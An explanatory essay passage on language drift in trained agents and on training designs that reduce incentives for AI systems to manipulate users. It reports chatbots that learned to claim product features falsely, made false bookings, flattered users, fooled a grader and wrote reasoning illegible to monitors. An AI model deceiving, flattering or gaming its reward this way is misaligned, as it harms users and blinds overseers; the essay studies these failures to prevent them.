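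- *Structural drift* is the loss of grammar. One speaker produced "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. The researchers measured this with log p(m), where p(m) is the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the message m.
- *Semantic drift* is the loss of literal meaning, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. The measure is log p(m | i), where the model also sees the image i. A fluent description of the wrong scene should do well on the first measure and badly on this one.
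- *Pragmatic drift* leaves a sentence that is grammatical and true, but the trained partner reads something into it that people do not. The sign of it is that the partner succeeds more often than people do.

These were the success rates on the harder pairs of scenes, where guessing gives 50 percent:

| How the speaker learned | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 98% | 50% |
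| Imitating human captions alone | 77% | 78% |
| Imitation, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation model | 79% | 69% |
| Reward only for choosing among the imitation model's sentences | 83% | 86% |

The speaker with the best score in training was useless to people.

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues then let a speaker network choose only from captions that people had written about the target image, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, its partner network picked the target 88 percent of the time and people picked it 92 percent of the time. When training also changed how both networks processed images, the partner's success rate rose to 96 percent and people's fell to 88 percent. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images, so people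 had to guess, but the partner picked the right one. The caption had come to carry an extra meaning for the two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or something about the brightness of the pixels.

### Keeping the words ordinary

One remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to freeze the speaker's knowledge of English and let reward affect only which of 20 candidate sentences it uses. This worked well with people, but the speaker can only say what the frozen model suggests.

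Continued imitation gives the agent more freedom. Training minimises

L = L(task) + α L(imitation),

where the second term measures how badly the agent predicts human sentences, and α sets how much that counts. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested this in a game where one agent translates French into English and another translates that English into German. Only the German earned reward. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

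With task reward alone, the German improved by 11.3 points and the English worsened by 10.2. Continued imitation with α at 0.1 improved the German by 11.8 points, but the English still drifted. Raising α to 1 or 5 stopped the drift but lowered the German score.

Seeded iterated learning largely avoided this trade-off. It repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current agent, called the student, to make a teacher.
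2. Train the teacher on task reward for a short time.
3. Have the teacher write messages, and train the student briefly to imitate them.
4. Use the improved student to make the next teacher.

The idea is that a student with little time to learn will pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's messages and miss the oddities. The German improved by 12.6 points, and the English stayed about as good as before. After most rounds, a language model also gave the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's, which fits this explanation.

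But when Lu and colleagues stopped the procedure partway and continued training with task reward, the English quickly got worse while the German kept improving. The procedure therefore has to continue for as long as the reward does. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) later combined it with continued imitation, because continued imitation alone could collapse late in training and the iterated procedure alone made the model worse at predicting human text. In all of these games the agents played with each other, so the results do not show how well people would have understood them.

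### Reasoning that people cannot read

Drift has since appeared in large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When developers reward only the final answer, the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then answered in clear prose. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. But the blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic, which has since found "illegible reasoning in a few reinforcement-learning environments" while training Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

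Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a milder example from the prose that users see. The Claude-style sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means "Only owners can merge" in plain English. When they trained small models, reinforcement learning caused more drift than imitation did on tasks that the starting model could not already do. Separate runs from the same starting model and data also drifted in different ways, so a model from one run might be unable to read the reasoning of a model from another.

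They also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This sounds like a proof that readable reasoning costs ability, but their definition of drift is very broad. It is the average over prompts x of

KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

which measures how far the model's probabilities π for reasoning and answers together are from those of human language, P. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and people give each of them half the time. A model that gives the right one with probability 0.99 has a drift of

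0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.01) ≈ 1.6,

even if its reasoning reads exactly like a person's. At 0.999 the drift is about 2.8. By this measure, being right more often than people is already drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but reply that human-like wrong reasoning followed by a right answer must have changed its meaning. That seems right for wrong reasoning. A model could also write correct reasoning in plain English that people seldom think of, and nobody would have trouble reading it.

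Practical evidence that making reasoning readable can reduce performance is more persuasive. DeepSeek's developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made R1-Zero's reasoning easier to read but hurt its performance. It is still unclear how much performance must be lost. Participants in the forum discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* compare the strange reasoning to personal shorthand and argue that it should fade if plain English is more efficient. The 2026 reports suggest that it has not disappeared.

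### Who has to understand it

The pact about Mike's hat was a convention, since both networks used it and another signal would have worked as well. It counts as drift only because people were supposed to understand the message too. "Martini" would puzzle an outsider just as much, but human partners don't expect a newcomer to know their private names. The speaker network had not learned to distinguish between its partner and an outsider. A new usage seems useful if everyone who has to act on it understands it, and if the agent can explain it in ordinary words to anyone else who needs to know.

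Who needs to understand a model's language depends on the task. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that such models, when prompted to, develop variants of language that may be more efficient than ordinary language for their task. Two robots clearing a table could use a code like this without causing problems until they drop a cup and a person has to find out why. Those who monitor a model for safety read its reasoning but take no part in the task, so a rising task score doesn't show whether they can still follow that reasoning.

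*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a test of whether two agents use a term the same way. Both agents judge the same events, and they may rely on the term only if they disagree about it rarely enough. They repeat the test later to catch drift, and renegotiate terms that fail. This cut disagreement by 72 to 96 percent in simulations and by 51 percent with fine-tuned language models. However, two agents can agree on a meaning that no person shares, so at least some of these tests would need a person as one of the parties.

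Live partners might prevent some drift by failing to understand the agent. When an agent says "Mike has a hat" to a person, the person will often choose the wrong picture, and the agent will lose reward. CerealBar and MultiRef could not test this, because the agent in both games acted but never spoke.

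## Training designs that weaken the incentive to influence the user

Some methods that keep an agent's language ordinary can also limit how much it learns to influence people. The best known is a penalty for moving away from a policy the developer already trusts. Other designs change when people judge the agent, which part of their reaction it learns from, or what it concludes from their approval. Williams and colleagues tried filters and safety data, but these often left the subtler kinds of influence in place. Each of the designs above has gaps too.

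### Staying close to a trusted policy

Let π_ref be the trusted policy and r(x, y) the reward for answer y to message x. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers the new policy gives, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term is zero if the policies are identical and grows as the new one favours answers the old one rarely gave.

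The best possible policy has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

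Suppose a manipulative answer starts with a probability of 1 percent, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer. Its odds start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). At β = 0.5, the odds become 7.39 to 99, which is a probability of 7.39 / 106.39, or about 7 percent.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the manipulative answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
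| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The penalty fails at low β because its total is limited. Always giving the manipulative answer incurs a penalty of β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, while the reward for that answer is almost 1 higher than before.

The formula has no term for harm, so a helpful new habit with the same starting probability and reward as a harmful one would spread just as much. A stronger penalty therefore also slows down what the agent should be learning from its users. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also points out that the best policy still gives bad answers some of the time if the starting policy did.

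Training can reduce flattery under a strong penalty for departing from the starting model, yet increase it under a weaker one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that this kind of training makes agreement with a user's mistake more common exactly when agreeing answers have the higher average of exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, not when they have the higher average reward. For example, if half of the starting answers agree with the mistake, corrections might always earn 1, while agreeing answers usually earn 0 but one in ten is charming enough to earn 3. Agreeing answers then earn only 0.3 on average, and at β = 2 their share falls from 50 to 45 percent. But it rises to 52 percent at β = 1 and 85 percent at β = 0.5, because a lower β gives more weight to the rare answers that earn 3. A developer who tested only β = 2 would conclude that this reward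 discourages flattery.

The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops the increase, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the answer agrees with a false belief. In the table's example, that amount would be 1, equal to the manipulative answer's advantage. The paper does not test this correction. It would require a program that reliably recognises such agreement even as training reinforces answers the program misses, and no such program exists for manipulation in general.

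Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a worse case, in which the reward is the sum of the answer's true value and an error. If very large errors are not rare enough, an agent can earn an enormous average reward while staying close to the trusted policy and being no more useful. For example, if the trusted policy gives an answer with an error of 1,000 once in 2,000 times, doubling that rate adds 0.5 to the average reward but only about 0.0002 to the KL term. The two public reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have such extreme errors, and capping the reward rules them out. A thumbs-up worth 1 is already capped, but the output of a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not be.

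*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent models were trained without the penalty because it slows learning. Those models were trained on rewards that a program computes, and the paper warns that omitting the penalty is riskier with learned rewards. An alternative is to stop training once the model has moved a chosen distance from its starting point. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty yields a higher measured reward than stopping early at the same distance, but not a higher true reward.

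A model that learns from live users goes through many rounds of training. If the developer resets the trusted policy to the latest version after every round, the model can move further from the original each time. At β = 0.5, the manipulative answer would go from 1 percent to 7, 36, 80 and 97 percent in four rounds, the same final share as after a single round at β = 0.125. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved a model that summarised posts. But resets also remove the long-term protection that a fixed trusted policy provides.

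### Asking again once the consequences are visible

Unlike the distance penalty, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward, by having the judge rate advice after seeing its result. People who rate advice straight after a conversation have to predict how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Once they have seen the result, the adviser has less to influence.

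The main test was a simulated shop. A customer needed, for example, a television with 8K resolution and could choose between three. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

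A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers in training in place of real people. It made their purchases and chose which of two shops had served them better. In one condition, it chose straight after the conversations. In the other, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements learned to claim features that the products did not have. It ended up with a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average outcome of −0.71. With delayed judgements, satisfaction was 0.41 and the outcome 0.18.

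Then 200 people each used one of two chatbots trained in these ways. They chose questions from a menu and read replies prepared in advance. They rated the service before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and again afterward.

| | Immediate judgements in training | Delayed judgements in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
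| Outcome score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (wanting to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

The first row is almost a tie, so a company that asked for ratings only at the end of the chat could not have told the honest chatbot from the dishonest one.

*RLHS* argues that consequences simulated by a model need not be accurate, as long as they are independent of what the agent said. If the simulator works out the result without seeing the conversation, the agent cannot improve the result by talking. When the chatbot's own, much weaker model simulated the consequences, the outcome score was still 0.12. The simulated customers also behaved realistically. In a separate check with ten shopping scenarios and 30 people for each, the language model preferred the same shop as the majority every time.

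But a shop is easy to simulate, because the simulator only had to check whether a product had a listed feature. No similar list shows what happens to someone who leaves their job on an agent's advice, and a simulator that overestimates how well such decisions turn out would teach the agent to encourage them. The people in the study also learned their results from a screen rather than by using a television themselves.

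Delaying the user's judgement doesn't help when the consequences stay hidden. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on delayed judgements mentioned only the $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain. Customers who didn't buy anything got no new information, so an agent could still gain by talking people out of a decision whose results would have exposed it, as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did.

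### Learning from what people ask for

A developer can also train a model only on what users say should change, ignoring how pleased they are. The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues comes close to this. If a customer writes that a television the model described as 8K is not 8K, training lowers the probability of the words that made the claim. A charming tone does not prevent this, though it might if the model were trained on the customer's star ratings.

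This removes part of the incentive and moves the rest. People can only correct what they notice, so the customer with the $950 dishwasher would not send a correction. A correction can also ask for flattery. If someone writes "stop criticising my plan", the method would train the model to comply. Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis supports this concern, because the hidden reward in it can include being told one is right. They warn that the method cannot distinguish harmless signals from hostile ones, though they suggest adding principles to the prompt that tells the model how to use the follow-up.

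In practice, the method also rewards answers to some extent for winning approval. Praise can raise the probability of the answer that earned it. A change of subject sometimes produced slightly positive scores, so a user who gave up and moved on could mildly reinforce the answer that had frustrated them. Selective updating, which keeps personal wishes out of the model's general behaviour, would at least stop one user's taste for flattery from affecting the answers other users get.

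Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test for manipulation. A direct test would repeat Williams and colleagues' four settings with users who reply in words instead of giving ratings. The false bookings would probably still occur, since those users would see nothing to correct.

### Approval as evidence

All of these designs still maximise the person's reaction or something derived from it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different arrangement, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person.

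In this game, approval is worth nothing in itself. Suppose an agent has put down a cup and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is near enough. People press "good" 90 percent of the time when they are satisfied and 30 percent of the time when they are not. After a press, the agent's estimate should rise to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 percent.

If the agent had first persuaded the person to press "good" 90 percent of the time either way, the same calculation would give 50 percent. The agent would learn nothing from the press, and the cup would be no closer. An agent that understands this has no reason to persuade people this way.

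People may also change how they act in order to teach the robot. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, while a robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1.00. But after seeing two staples the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, and after seeing one of each it would make 50 of both, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each as a signal to the robot, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

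The difficulty is that the robot needs an accurate model of how the person's behaviour depends on θ. If the agent with the cup wrongly assumes that persuaded people press "good" only 30 percent of the time when dissatisfied, it will treat approval that it produced itself as evidence of what "near" means, and raise its estimate to 75 percent. In a simulated navigation task with simulated teachers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot assumed people to be. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same path. The robot did best when it assumed people were somewhat unreliable.

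Other work has made the games larger but has not solved this problem. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier games had about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated play, but in its model both players receive the true reward after every round, which an agent with a live user does not. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a robot serves several people who want different things, each person may have a reason to mislead it about what they want.

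### When the agent changes what people want

The game also assumes that θ stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, θₜ represents a person's wants, beliefs and feelings at time t, and the agent's actions can affect θₜ₊₁.

A simple example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one is worth −100 by his present standards, and doing nothing is worth 0. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each is worth +100 to him. An agent that maximises his total satisfaction over three steps, judging each step by his standards at the time, will convert him because doing so scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Bob would object to this beforehand, but once converted he would object to being changed back.

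This problem also affects delayed judgement. If an agent has changed what someone wants, asking them a year later only yields a judgement based on their changed wants. The problem doesn't arise for facts such as whether a television is 4K or 8K, because these don't depend on what the customer wants.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an agent could have in such cases.

| Whose standards count | Main weakness |
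|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | They cannot change their mind later |
| Those they would have developed without the agent | The agent cannot help them develop better ones |
| Theirs at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they change | Doing nothing is often the only option |
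| Theirs right now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait and other quick tricks still pay |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the agent | Doing nothing is often the only option |

Even relying on someone's original standards does not always prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. An agent acting on that ambition would push him into becoming a poet and keep him there.

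Planning less far ahead also solves only part of the problem. It stops the agent from persuading users slowly over time, but it also makes the agent ignore long-term harms, such as the trust a site loses through clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must choose between an agent that is safe but often passive and one that relies on somebody's judgement of which influence is acceptable. Their examples are tiny and use no data from real people, but they are enough to show that each objective can fail.

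They also note that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome, if the story isn't about conspiracy theories. This matters for conventions because an agent that was never allowed to change how people speak could not be constructive or malleable in Santoro and colleagues' sense. The last objective in the table suggests a workable rule. When a pair starts calling an awkward shape "martini", both partners are better off by their old standards and their new ones. Someone who has been talked into calling a distant cup "near" is worse off by their old standard, so the agent should move the cup instead.

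### Before a model learns from live users

Nobody has tested these designs together, but a developer could combine them in a procedure like this one.

1. **Test the reward first.** Check whether it scores agreement with users' mistakes above correction, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* did for public reward models. In that study, the result predicted the direction of change. Where agreeing answers scored higher, choosing among more answers made a model more sycophantic, and where corrections did, less. Look at the highest scores as well as the averages.

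2. **Train on reactions that people can base on facts.** These include specific corrections, code that users keep after running it, and ratings they give once they know the result. Give immediate praise little or no weight, especially for claims the user cannot check, such as a booking made out of sight. Cap the reward, limit how much each account contributes, and weight people's feedback by reliability with care for those whose needs are unusual.

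3. **Keep some evidence out of training.** Ask a random sample of users weeks later whether the advice worked, and compare what the agent reported with the records of what it did. Have other people judge some conversations too, since *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more. Leave some users with the original model, so that user adaptation does not pass for progress.

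4. **Measure distance from the original policy.** Use the version from before any live feedback, not last week's, and set a limit in advance.

5. **Decide beforehand what stops the loop.** Stop if approval rises while the held-back results get worse, if any group of users does worse, if the agent becomes less accurate about its own work, or if it passes the distance limit. A sudden jump in the size of the training updates is another warning sign. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, where a language model marked mathematics answers, such a jump coincided with the model learning to fool the marker. Restore the last good version, and do not let a popular A/B test overrule the decision.

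In the shopping study, this rule would have caught the dishonest chatbot through its regret rate.

Small groups are harder to protect. If 10,000 users answer the delayed questions and 2 percent of them are especially easy to influence, the developer has 200 answers from that group. The developer would probably notice if the share who were satisfied fell by ten percentage points, but a fall of three could easily be chance. The developer also has to know who belongs to the group, and the agent may be better at recognising them than the developer.

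The held-back measures also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who tries twenty versions and releases the one with the best delayed ratings is selecting for those ratings, even though no version was trained on them. Developers should therefore not look at some of the evidence until they have chosen a version, and should change the questions from time to time.
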